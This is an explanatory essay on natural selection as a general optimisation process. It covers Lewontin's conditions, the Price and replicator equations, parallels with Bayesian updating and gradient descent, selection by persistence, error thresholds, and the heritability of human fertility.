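# Natural selection as a universal optimisation process, and whether AI could free human values from it

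## How natural selection works and what it would mean to escape it

Natural selection is the process by which some heritable variants in a population leave more successors than others, so that the population changes over generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea in 1858, and Darwin used it to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings. He gave the example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They leave more pups, the pups inherit the long legs, and in time most wolves have long legs, though no breeder has selected for them.

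Natural selection produced the human brain and shaped many of the things people crave, fear and admire. If competition to leave descendants produced human desires, it may also change them in the future. Some writers expect selection to act on anything else that varies and gets copied, from customs to software. Whether people could decide which values last depends on how selection works and what would count as escaping it.

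### What selection needs

An optimisation process is any process that reliably moves a system towards states that rank higher on some measure, whether or not anyone intends it. An engineer who tests wing shapes and keeps the best is running one deliberately. Natural selection is an unintended optimisation process whose measure is fitness, which is the number of copies or successors a variant leaves, usually compared with its rivals.

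Fitness in this sense is a property of the variant, not of any one individual that carries it. If a long-legged wolf dies in a rockfall before it breeds, its death is not evidence about the fitness of long legs. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, called it "seriously misleading" to equate selection with mere differences in reproduction. For selection to occur, those differences have to come from the creature's design.

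Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions, which biologists and philosophers still use as the standard statement:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Differences in fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Inheritance: parents and offspring are alike in whatever makes the difference.

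These conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through genes or teaching. They don't require scarcity either. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises, although neither takes anything from the other. The conditions don't require organisms, either. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group, who put strands of RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies them. When the experimenters added a chemical that slows copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present, so a variant's fitness is relative to its surroundings.

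The three conditions are a guide rather than a strict law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects two kinds of counterexample. In the first, two variants leave the same average number of offspring, but one takes over because it breeds twice as fast. In the second, all three conditions hold but the population doesn't change, because selection keeps a stable mix of variants. This can happen when individuals with two different versions of a gene do better than individuals with two copies of the same version.

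### Selection and luck

Suppose half of a population has some trait, and those with it leave an average of 1.1 offspring each while those without it leave 1.0. Every 100 parents then leave 55 offspring with the trait and 50 without, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. This 10% advantage compounds, so if nothing interferes, the share reaches 72% after ten generations and 99% after about fifty.

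Chance can also change how common a trait is. Biologists call this drift, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* explains it with an urn of coloured balls. Someone who draws a handful blindfolded ignores colour, but the handful will still seldom match the proportions in the urn. Selection is like looking into the urn and picking the red balls. In one widely discussed account, drift is sampling in which the heritable differences between individuals play no causal part, and selection is sampling in which they do. Philosophers still dispute whether the distinction is that clear, and some think it depends on the mathematical model one picks.

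Drift matters most in small populations. If chance picks just 20 successors from the offspring in the example, the trait's share will typically differ from the expected 52.4% by about 11 percentage points, far more than the 2.4 points that selection adds. With 10,000 successors, the typical difference is half a point. The spread of a variant among a handful of competitors is therefore weak evidence that it had any advantage.

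### The Price equation

In the example so far, every child of a parent with the trait has the trait. Often that is false, above all for anything that people learn. George Price, an American chemist and journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a formula that keeps the two sources of change apart:

W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a parent's value for the trait. If z is 1 for parents with the trait and 0 for those without it, the average of z is the share of the population with the trait, and ΔZ is the change in that share from one generation to the next. A parent leaves w offspring, and W is the average of w across all parents. Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring.

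The first term on the right is the selection term. Cov means covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together, and it is positive when parents with the trait leave more offspring than parents without it. The second is the transmission term. E means an average over all parents, so this term measures how offspring systematically differ from their parents, with more weight on parents who have more offspring.

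In the example, the average number of offspring, W, is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.025. The transmission term is zero because everyone breeds true. Dividing 0.025 by 1.05 gives 0.024, the same rise of 2.4 percentage points as before.

If 5% of the offspring of parents with the trait now abandon it, the selection term is still 0.025. The transmission term is −0.0275, which is half the population times 1.1 offspring times a loss of 0.05. The two terms add up to −0.0025, so the trait's share falls from 50% to 49.8%, even though parents with the trait still have 10% more offspring than the rest.

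| | Everyone breeds true | 5% abandon the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Selection term | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Transmission term | 0 | −0.0275 |
| Share in the next generation | 52.4% | 49.8% |

So teaching, persuasion or choice can cancel selection, but only for as long as they continue. If 5% of carriers abandon the trait in every generation, its share settles at 45%, where the two terms balance. Eliminating the trait would take a loss of more than 9% per generation. If the losses stop, the trait grows from 45% to roughly 90% in about 25 generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Samir Okasha's view that a system in which the two terms exactly balance is still under natural selection. That seems right, because the selection pressure is still present and is only being offset.

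The formula is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms. It cannot be used to predict anything about the generation after next without added assumptions, such as the fixed rates in the figures above. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) accepts the comparison and replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. He values the equation because it defines selection for any kind of thing, living or not. He also shows that the selection term equals the amount of variation in the trait multiplied by the strength of the trait's link with fitness, so there is no selection if either is zero.

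The size of the transmission term depends on what does the copying. For genes it is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations arise without regard to their usefulness (Nettle 2020, *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*). People copy one another much less faithfully, and their errors are consistently biased. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner taking songs from five singers of the previous generation. In one run the singers of intricate songs had the most prestige and attracted the most pupils, so selection favoured intricacy. But the pupils forgot the surprising passages and filled in something more obvious, and the songs grew simpler in every generation. Two other runs produced nearly the same result, one because simple songs attracted more pupils and the other through forgetting alone, so no one could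 tell from the songs alone which process had produced them.

A large transmission term means that selection need not determine how a culture changes, which leaves some hope of choosing values. But in the simulation, the change came from singers forgetting, not from anyone choosing. Nettle points out that biases in human learning may be products of earlier genetic selection. If so, a custom that spreads against cultural selection may do so because it suits an evolved mind. He also doubts whether the framework fits culture at all, because when two colleagues revise an idea by sending it back and forth, neither is parent or offspring, and there is no good way to count the idea's descendants.

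### Why creatures want food and not fitness

Natural selection has produced creatures that want food, sex and the respect of their neighbours rather than fitness itself, even though it ranks variants by fitness.

Selection can only keep or discard dispositions according to how they have worked out on average, over many lives. It cannot adjust an individual animal's behaviour to suit its situation. Nor can an animal observe its own fitness, which is determined only after it has made its decisions. But it can detect sweetness, an attractive mate, or deference from others. In ancestral conditions these tended to go with survival and offspring, so animals that pursued them directly did well without needing to know why.

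The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers", which the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* treats as a central principle of evolutionary biology. Taste is the usual example. Human taste buds suit a world in which calories were scarce. If they tracked fitness itself, people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers dull. They do not, and evolution is too slow to have adapted taste to a world in which calories are plentiful.

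One can object that this confuses two levels of explanation. A chess program also does nothing but execute instructions, yet we say it is trying to win. The difference shows in unfamiliar circumstances. A good chess program's moves still tend towards checkmate in a position that nobody has ever played. A person with unlimited cheap sugar keeps seeking it, even where that shortens life. What people want no longer matches what once made wanting it useful, and this gap makes it possible to talk of escape.

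Evolved values are desires and moral attitudes that exist because they, or the dispositions behind them, once helped their bearers spread. Chosen values are values that agents adopt or keep because they endorse them on reflection, whatever their effect on fitness. A value can be both. Most parents love their children for reasons that selection explains well, and most would, on reflection, keep that love even if it meant having fewer descendants. Whether a value is chosen depends on what keeps it in place now. Requiring it to have no evolutionary history would rule out every human value, because people reflect with evolved brains.

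### Defying, stopping and redirecting

"Escaping natural selection" can mean any of three things, and a success in one sense can be a complete failure in another.

Defying selection means acting against one's own fitness. A couple who use birth control and never have children do this without any special technology or political power. But selection continues, because the next generation comes from other people. If the wish to have no children is at all heritable, through genes or upbringing, fewer people will inherit it.

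Stopping selection requires removing one of the conditions it depends on. A gardener who buys fresh seed every spring does this on a small scale. Some of the plants do better than others, but none of them is a parent of next year's plants, so the flower bed never adapts to the garden. Planting cuttings from a single bush would have much the same effect by removing the variation. Neither method affects plants outside the garden, and selection continues at the seed merchant's farm.

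Selection can change form without stopping. In *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on whether AI systems will evolve selfish drives, Boudry and Friederich argue that selection has weakened among people in rich countries, where the high birth and death rates that drove it have fallen. That is fair as far as early death goes, but selection can also act through differences in reproduction, as it did among Lewontin's bacteria, which were not starving. A population in which every child survives may still be under strong selection if some people have four children, others have none, and the difference runs in families.

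Redirecting selection means deciding which variants it favours, as a dog breeder does. The dogs vary, the pups take after their parents, and some dogs leave many more descendants than others, so all three conditions hold, but the breeder decides which dogs mate. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. The result is nearly the opposite of what competition in the wild tends to produce.

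If domestication means control of reproduction, then escape from natural selection through domestication is fragile. House cats are at best half domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that get away and breed on their own go feral, and are again subject to blind selection. Controlling reproduction also does not guarantee a good result. Some breeders have deliberately bred vicious dogs, and growers trying to breed better potatoes have sometimes produced poisonous ones.

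Redirecting selection may not amount to escaping it. A breeder can be described as just another part of the dog's environment, and the genes of cocker spaniels as having found a clever way of getting people to copy them. Boudry and Friederich call this description "not strictly wrong" but misleading, since the breeder's wishes already explain the floppy ears. They are right about dogs, but breeders are a harder case because they also differ from one another and compete. If customers want small dogs, a breeder who insists on large ones may go out of business, in which case the market determines which standard survives. To redirect selection permanently, someone has to prevent competition from determining who does the selecting.

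### What to ask of each case

The same questions apply to farming customs, AI models and colonies in space. The first is what varies. We have to specify the unit, because selection among small units can work against selection among the larger ones that contain them. Lewontin describes a mould in which a mutant particle outbreeds the normal kind inside the cell, while any mould that carries only the mutant dies. The second question is what successors inherit and how faithfully, which determines how much teaching and choice can affect the transmission term. The third is whether a variant spreads because it helps its bearers, because it pleases whoever does the selecting, or by chance among a few competitors. The fourth is how fast the change happens, since any deliberate response has to be quicker than the change it is meant to control. Human generations take decades, while those of Spiegelman's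 RNA took minutes. The last question is whether escape means defying selection, stopping it or redirecting it, and who would have to keep that up.

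## Is natural selection the only optimisation process that applies everywhere?

The same questions can apply to farming customs, AI models and space colonies only if selection acts on more than genes. The idea that selection applies everywhere combines three claims. The first is that selection can work in any material that can hold varied, self-copying things. The second is that selection produced every other optimiser, and that all of them remain subject to it. The third, and boldest, is that no other process applies as widely. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

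### Selection in any material

In his 1983 paper "Universal Darwinism", the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins argued that only Darwinian selection could, even in principle, explain "adaptive complexity" (reported in Lewens 2021, *Universal Darwinism*). An eye is the usual example, because its many parts work together to do something useful. Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, infers from this that if we ever found life on another planet, we would have good reason to think it too had evolved by natural selection.

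Dawkins argued partly by ruling out rival theories to natural selection, above all Lamarck's theory that creatures pass on what they acquire through use. A blacksmith's work strengthens his arms but wears out his knees, and if the effects of use were inherited, his children would inherit both. Arms respond well to exercise because earlier selection favoured muscles that did, so Lamarck's theory relies on the kind of adaptation it is supposed to explain.

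This argument is about what selection can do, and it doesn't show where selection is at work. In the Edge conversation *This Is My Vision of "Life"*, Dawkins says only that coded information able to copy itself "potentially could be the basis" for Darwinian selection. In his notebook *Darwin Machines, Universal Darwinism*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi lists two things besides the evolution of species that we know work this way: the immune systems of vertebrates, in which the cells that best bind to an invader multiply, and some computer programs. Many people think that science, business routines, cultures and the wiring of individual brains are Darwinian too, but Shalizi treats each as a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

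The claim that selection can work on many different materials holds up well. Selection works on both RNA in a test tube and programs in a computer, which have little in common physically.

### The same equation in other fields

If selection were unique, we might expect its mathematics to be unique as well. It isn't. The standard model of selection in a large population is the replicator equation:

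new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

Bayes' rule describes how to revise the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ average likelihood

The likelihood is the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a flask holds three strains of bacteria, whose cells leave an average of one, two and three successors. Suppose also that a doctor thinks a patient has one of three illnesses, and orders a test that comes out positive in 20%, 40% or 60% of cases, depending on the illness. If the strains' shares of the population match the doctor's initial probabilities for the illnesses, in the same order, they still match after one generation and one positive test, and after a second generation and a second, independent positive test.

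| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cells, or probability of illness | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Successors per cell | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of a positive test | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share or probability after one round | 29.4% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Share or probability after two rounds | 14.3% | 34.3% | 51.4% |

In *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), Harper sets out this match term by term and points out that the replicator equation is more general than Bayesian updating. A strain's fitness may depend on which other strains are in the flask, but the chance that a patient with illness A tests positive doesn't depend on how likely the doctor thought illness B was. Shalizi found the same match independently. His *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation. A doctor who never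 considered a fourth illness will not arrive at it by updating, just as selection alone will not put a fourth strain in the flask.

Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, goes further and concludes that natural selection literally is Bayesian inference. That doesn't follow, because an investor's portfolio obeys the same equation without making inferences. Each stock's new share is its old share times its return, divided by the average return. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, points out more generally that the replicator equation describes any proportional growth in which the shares add up to one. Iacovacci also notes that the match with Bayes' rule holds only in infinitely large populations without mutation. In real populations, mutation supplies new variants and chance removes many of them.

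Computer scientists have their own version, an algorithm called multiplicative weights, which they use to choose among options of unknown quality. A gambler who follows ten tipsters might start by trusting them equally. After each race she multiplies each tipster's weight by slightly more than one if his tip paid off, or slightly less than one if it didn't, and rescales the weights so they add up to one. *Making the most of potential* shows that as she makes these adjustments smaller and smaller, her rule approaches the replicator equation.

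*Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012) proves that sexual populations follow this algorithm when fitness differences are small. It treats each gene as a player in a game, and the versions of that gene as the player's possible moves. Every player receives the same payoff, the organism's fitness. Sex keeps reshuffling the genes, so the success of a version depends on how well it does on average with the other genes it is combined with. If two versions are equally common, and one does 1% better than average and the other 1% worse, the better one rises from 50% to 50.5% in a generation.

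Their later paper, *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), presents this as an answer to how evolution could have produced so much in three and a half billion years, since multiplicative weights is a surprisingly powerful algorithm. It also claims that the algorithm maximises a trade-off between performance and diversity. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, extended the match to large differences in fitness but rejected that claim. They showed that any population that settles down has the supposedly maximised property, even if it is stuck in a poor state, so the shared algorithm is not evidence that evolution finds good solutions.

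The widest comparison comes from the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation and rewrites it as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a trait, or an adjustable number in a computer program, and Δθ is its change in one step. The force f is the slope of performance, or how much performance improves per unit increase in θ. M determines how far a given force moves θ. The bias b covers changes from other sources, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

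In natural selection on a single trait, M is the trait's variance. If the variance in wolves' leg length is 4 square centimetres, and each extra centimetre raises relative fitness by 0.1, selection lengthens the average leg by 0.4 centimetres in a generation. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, has the same form: it moves each adjustable number in the direction that reduces error, and M is the step size, which the programmer sets. Frank fits Bayesian updating, Newton's method and the popular training algorithm Adam into the same equation.

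He describes this as a "notational partition" of change into parts, not an empirical discovery. It is useful because it shows that separate fields have been solving the same problem. The common mathematics therefore counts against the idea that selection is unique, but it doesn't show that learning is a kind of natural selection, since the gambler's tipsters don't reproduce.

### What other optimisers need

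The equations say nothing about what has to be in place before a process can run, and here selection does stand out.

| Process | What it needs | Where its goal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variation, inheritance, unequal numbers of successors | No one sets a goal |
| Gradient descent | Adjustable numbers, a measure of error with a slope, a computer | The programmer who picks the measure |
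| Bayesian updating | A list of hypotheses, starting probabilities, evidence | Whoever asks the question |
| Markets | Property, prices, contracts that people keep | Buyers, in proportion to what they spend |
| Deliberate design | A mind that can predict the results of its choices | The designer |

Gradient descent will make a network better at recognising cats or at writing insults, depending on which errors the programmer counts. Markets supply what buyers will pay for, so a rich person's whim may affect what is produced more than a poor person's hunger. Natural selection has no comparable input that sets a goal. Fitness is only a count of successors, though it may look like a goal.

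This difference supports the claim that selection came first. Brains evolved, and people used theirs to invent markets, statistics and gradient descent. As far as anyone knows, every goal-directed optimiser on Earth traces back to natural selection.

But a process can originate in selection without remaining under its control. During a training run, gradient descent usually adjusts a single set of numbers, which doesn't compete with other sets or reproduce, so the three conditions don't hold inside the run. Selection may operate outside the run if companies keep profitable training methods and drop the rest. An engineer who finds evolution too slow can use gradient descent instead, but selection will still operate outside her computer, because programs that people keep and copy become more common than those they delete.

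That is correct, but it leaves open how much selection affects the result. Competition among manufacturers determines which pocket calculators people use, but it doesn't change the answer they give for seven times eight. An optimiser "stays subject to selection" in a sense that matters only if selection among its users or makers changes what it aims at.

On the broad definition of an optimisation process, natural selection is not the only one that applies so widely. Gas released in one corner of a sealed box spreads out until it fills the box. Physicists measure this as a rise in entropy, which happens reliably even where nothing is copied or inherited, so it applies more widely than selection. But a rise in entropy alone does not build complex, useful things such as eyes. A more defensible claim is that selection is the only known process that builds such things without a goal from outside.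 This is close to what Dawkins argued, and is much weaker than the claim that selection governs everything.

### When selection leaves everyone worse off

In the simplest models, selection improves the population it acts on, as people often assume it always does. Iacovacci shows that if each type's fitness is fixed and there is no mutation, average fitness rises in every generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. For the three strains of bacteria, that is 0.61 ÷ 1.7, or 0.36, so the average number of successors rises from 1.7 to 2.06. The statistician Ronald Fisher called a result of this kind the fundamental theorem of natural selection.

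The theorem fails when fitness depends on who else is in the population. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of conflict between individual and common interests, is an example. Suppose individuals meet in random pairs, each either cooperates or defects, and their successors inherit the same behaviour. Two cooperators leave 1.5 successors each, and two defectors leave 0.5 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 2.5 and the cooperator leaves none.

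Start with 1,000 individuals, of whom 90% cooperate. Cooperators leave an average of 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35 successors. Defectors leave 0.9 × 2.5 plus 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.3. The average for the whole population is 1.445, so by the replicator equation the defectors' share rises from 10% to 10% × 2.3 ÷ 1.445, or 15.9%. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

| Generation | Defectors | Average successors | Population |
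|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.45 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.35 | 2,034 |
| 4 | 52% | 1.11 | 3,419 |
| 6 | 84% | 0.73 | 3,479 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.51 | 1,461 |
| 12 | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 93 |

In every generation, defectors have more successors than cooperators, and average fitness falls. The population dies out by about the nineteenth generation. Without defectors, it would have grown by half each generation.

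Selection is still working normally when a variant spreads and destroys its population, because selection ranks variants against their rivals within that population. A variant can also save its population without gaining on those rivals. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, imagines a gene that leads its bearer to save the whole species. The gene doesn't become more common, because its bearer also saves everyone who lacks it.

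The model leaves out anything that might help cooperation survive. Cooperators could do much better if individuals could choose their partners, or if many separate groups competed and the ones full of defectors died out. But those are further conditions, and we would have to check for them in each case.

### Selection by persistence

Some people use "selection" in a wider sense, to mean that the things we find tend to be the things that last. In this sense, anything that keeps existing is a success, including a granite boulder or a tune that people can't get out of their heads. Humans might count as an enormous success too, because they might one day live around other stars. If success is measured in copies of genes, however, the behaviour of people in rich countries looks like failure, because they have far fewer children than they could afford.

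Persistence and relative fitness can conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, natural selection in the ordinary sense favours defectors until nothing is left. Redefining the winner as whatever lasts changes the measure rather than describing the same process more generally. We can't tell from evolution's record which measure is the true one, because for most of history copying DNA and lasting a long time went together. If people someday replaced their DNA with some other molecule, they would fail completely at copying DNA but might still last a very long time.

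Persistence also works differently from copying. Suppose 500 planets have robust biospheres, with a 99% chance of surviving each million years, and another 500 have fragile ones, with a 90% chance. After 50 million years, about 303 robust biospheres and 3 fragile ones remain. The robust share has risen from 50% to 99% because the fragile biospheres died out faster, even though no biosphere reproduced or improved.

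Selection by survival is awkward to apply when there is only one of something. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has tried to use it to defend the Gaia hypothesis, on which life and its surroundings form a system that tends to keep the Earth habitable. But there is only one Earth, so it can't outbreed competitors. Arthur and Wilkinson's *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (2026) favours the Gaia hypothesis but describes selection by survival as almost a tautology, since things that survive must have properties that let them survive. Applied to the Earth, it amounts to the claim that we wouldn't be here if the planet had become uninhabitable.

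They see two ways to extend the idea. The first is to suppose that the surviving thing also changes. A biosphere might gain stabilising features by chance, and the longer it lasts, the more of them it can accumulate. Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative mechanisms for Gaia*, modelled a set of biospheres like this and found that selection by survival alone can raise a biosphere's chance of surviving. But the model still uses many biospheres. An observer who looks only at the survivors will see a history of lucky improvements, though nothing steered any one biosphere towards the changes that helped it.

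The second way, which Arthur and Wilkinson call sequential selection, does work in a population of one. Suppose a planet's living system switches between an unstable arrangement that lasts a million years on average and a stable one that lasts 99 million. Over a long enough period, the planet spends 99% of its time in the stable arrangement. This requires no competing planets, because the one planet goes through repeated trials. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) builds on such cases and treats Lewontin's three conditions as only one of several ways to produce adaptation.

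Sequential selection works only if the system survives its failures, because a planet that loses all its life in an unstable period never gets another trial. So persistence can optimise a population of one in a weak sense as long as every failure is recoverable, but it doesn't protect against irreversible failures.

### Copying errors and too few generations

Even where things do copy themselves, selection may achieve very little. One limit, which the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971, comes from copying errors. Suppose a perfect RNA strand of 1,000 letters makes twice as many copies as a strand with any mistake in it. If the chance of an error is 0.05% per letter, about 61% of the perfect strand's copies are also perfect. Twice 61% is more than 100%, so the perfect strand persists, at about 21% of the population. If the error rate is 0.1%, only 37% of the copies are perfect. Twice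 37% is less than 100%, so the perfect strand dies out, even though it is still the fittest.

The general condition is

σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1

where σ is the perfect strand's advantage, u is the error rate per letter and L is the number of letters. The highest error rate that satisfies it is the error threshold. For a given advantage, a message ten times as long needs copying about ten times as accurate. (The formula ignores the rare case in which a second error repairs the first.)

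The same arithmetic applies loosely to culture. If a craft has ten steps and an apprentice learns each one correctly 90% of the time, only 35% of apprentices learn the whole craft. Unless apprentices can correct their mistakes later, masters of the complete version would need nearly three times as many apprentices as their rivals to keep it going. DNA is copied far more accurately. Yudkowsky gives its error rate as about one in 100 million per letter per generation, which is why selection can build on its own earlier results for millions of generations.

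Yudkowsky argues that companies don't evolve the way organisms do. They vary, compete and sometimes die, and a few produce spin-offs. But much of a company's character comes from the people who run it, and a chief executive can't be copied. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection from more than four generations ago have been lost. Companies have had perhaps ten generations, while a gene with a 3% advantage takes about 768 to spread, by his figures, and only then can another gene that depends on it begin to spread.

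Bankruptcy does remove incompetent firms, but Yudkowsky compares this to our seeing fewer short-lived stars. Differences in lifespan affect which stars we see today, but long-lived stars don't pass on their longevity. If half of all firms fail, selection provides one bit of information per firm, equivalent to one yes-or-no choice. A company's complicated features take hundreds of bits to specify, and people designed nearly all of those features.

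A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that firms copy one another's successful ideas without having offspring. The objection is serious because Lewontin's conditions don't require a successor to be a child. Another reader doubted that firms copy well, pointing out that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, although advocates had been promoting it since the 1930s. Both may be right. Imitation lets selection act on business practices much faster than spin-offs would, but patchy imitation limits how much selection can build up.

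Yudkowsky's other example is a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself. It would copy its instructions almost perfectly, so any useful change could be inherited. But he argues that its designers could encrypt the instructions so that any error scrambles them completely, which leaves hardly any variation for selection to act on. Even if an inheritable fault let a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, the machines would run out of material long before selection made a noticeable difference. If each weighs a trillionth of a milligram, one machine would need only about 142 doublings to reach the mass of the Earth, which would take less than two days. In that time the faster type would gain on the slower by about one part in a million.

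This is a good argument that such machines wouldn't evolve new organs, but as another reader of the post pointed out, it doesn't show that selection among them would be harmless. Suppose each machine has a circuit that makes it stop copying, and one machine in a trillion lacks it. When the others stop, that machine's descendants keep copying. Selection didn't have to create the defect, so a single round of it is enough for disaster. Weak copying and few generations limit the complexity that selection can produce, but not the damage it can do by picking out a simple, dangerous existing variant.

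### Strength, speed and values

The common complaint that evolution is slow and stupid is therefore only partly right. A variant with a 1% advantage takes about 460 generations to go from half of a population to 99% of it. That is more than 11,000 years for people and about 15 months for a program that copies itself once a day. New variants can also come from engineers or learning algorithms instead of random errors, so selection can pick among well-made options. But then most of the useful information comes from the engineers, and we have to ask how far competition determines what they try to make. We can't answer that just by knowing that selection can act on anything that copies itself.

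It also doesn't tell us which values will last. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 90% of the population cooperating, an authority penalises anyone who exploits a cooperator, so that a defector who does so leaves 1.25 successors instead of 2.5. Cooperators still leave 1.35 successors on average, but defectors now leave only 1.175. Selection continues, but it now favours cooperators, whose share rises to 91.2% in the next generation and keeps rising.

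With this penalty, cooperators gain ground only if they start as more than two-thirds of the population. If the authority had waited until the fourth generation, when defectors were already in the majority, the same penalty would have come too late. Defectors also start to spread again if the authority lifts the penalty while any of them remain.

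## Contraception and falling birth rates

Contraception is the usual example of people defying natural selection. Before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex and had it tended to have children, whether or not they wanted them. People still desire sex but can now use condoms and pills to avoid having children, much as they still like sugar even though it is no longer good for them.

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if birth rates at each age stayed as they are now. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts it at 2.25 for the world, down from 3.31 in 1990. The replacement level is the rate that keeps a population the same size in the long run. According to the Pew Research Center, Africa is the only region above the global replacement level, with a rate of 4.0.

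Some recent national figures are much lower. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports 2025 fertility rates of 1.51 in Mexico, 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. At Colombia's rate, each generation is about half the size of the one before. The article also reports an estimate by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that the world rate for 2026 is at most 2.19, compared with a replacement rate of about 2.20. They accept that measurement error could explain a gap this small.

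### Why selection continues

Selection on family size continues even when a couple decides not to have children. It would stop only if every couple had the same number of children, or if differences in family size were unrelated to anything parents pass on to their children.

In 1930 Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews this and later work on the heritability of fertility, which is the share of the variation in family size within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it by checking whether identical twins are more alike in family size than fraternal twins are. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, heritability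 was close to zero before birth rates began to fall and rose to between 0.4 and 0.5 during the decline.

This rise makes sense because a stronger wish for children made little difference to family size when couples had little control over births, but a large difference once they could choose. So selection continued after contraception spread, and may have begun to act on inherited differences that it hadn't acted on before.

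Contraception can also weaken selection. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* argues that birth control at first made family sizes more varied, because some women used it and others didn't, but reduced the opportunity for selection once it became widespread. If nearly everyone has one or two children, inherited differences have less effect on family size. The strength of selection depends on how much family sizes differ and on how much of that difference parents pass on.

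### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a formula that combines these two quantities:

R = h² × S

R is the response, the change in a trait's average over one generation. S is the selection differential, which is the average for the parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for the whole population. The heritability is written h², and the whole symbol stands for a single number.

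In a hypothetical group of ten women, two have no children, three have one, three have two, one has three and one has four. They have 16 children between them, an average of 1.6. But the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children, because large families contain more of the children. The selection differential is 2.5 − 1.6, or 0.9. If the heritability is 0.3, the next generation will average 0.27 more children, or 1.87. In the terms of the Price equation, selection adds 0.9 and imperfect transmission removes 0.63.

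The result depends heavily on heritability. Collins and Page give a range of 0.2 to 0.4 for modern populations, so the ten women's daughters would have between 0.18 and 0.36 more children than their mothers. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a lower estimate of about 0.15. *No genome-wide correlations and little shared genetic architecture between reproductive life-history traits* compares the DNA of 4,602 unrelated women and estimates 0.128, with a standard error of 0.098, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

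DNA comparisons of this kind tend to give low figures because they miss rare variants, while twin studies may give high ones. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, found that part of the apparent heritability of American earnings arose because twins often work at the same firm. When they left those pairs out, the heritability of the part of pay that depends on the employer fell substantially. Twin studies could overstate the heritability of fertility in the same way if a woman is more likely to have a baby because her twin has just had one.

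### Will birth rates recover?

Collins and Page added the breeder's equation to the model that the United Nations uses for its population projections. The original model assumed that fertility in countries with small families would fluctuate around a long-term average. They replaced this with inherited fertility, using a heritability of 0.3 and generations of 30 years. Their median projection for the world fertility rate at the end of the century was 2.21 instead of 1.82. Their median projection for world population in 2100 was 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. In North America, projected fertility rose to 2.67 instead of 1.85.

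The rise depends on the assumption that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events. Under that formula, the average child's family is always one child larger than the average woman's, so the selection differential is always 1. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, whatever level it starts from. Over 80 years that comes to 0.8 children, almost exactly the gap between the two North American projections.

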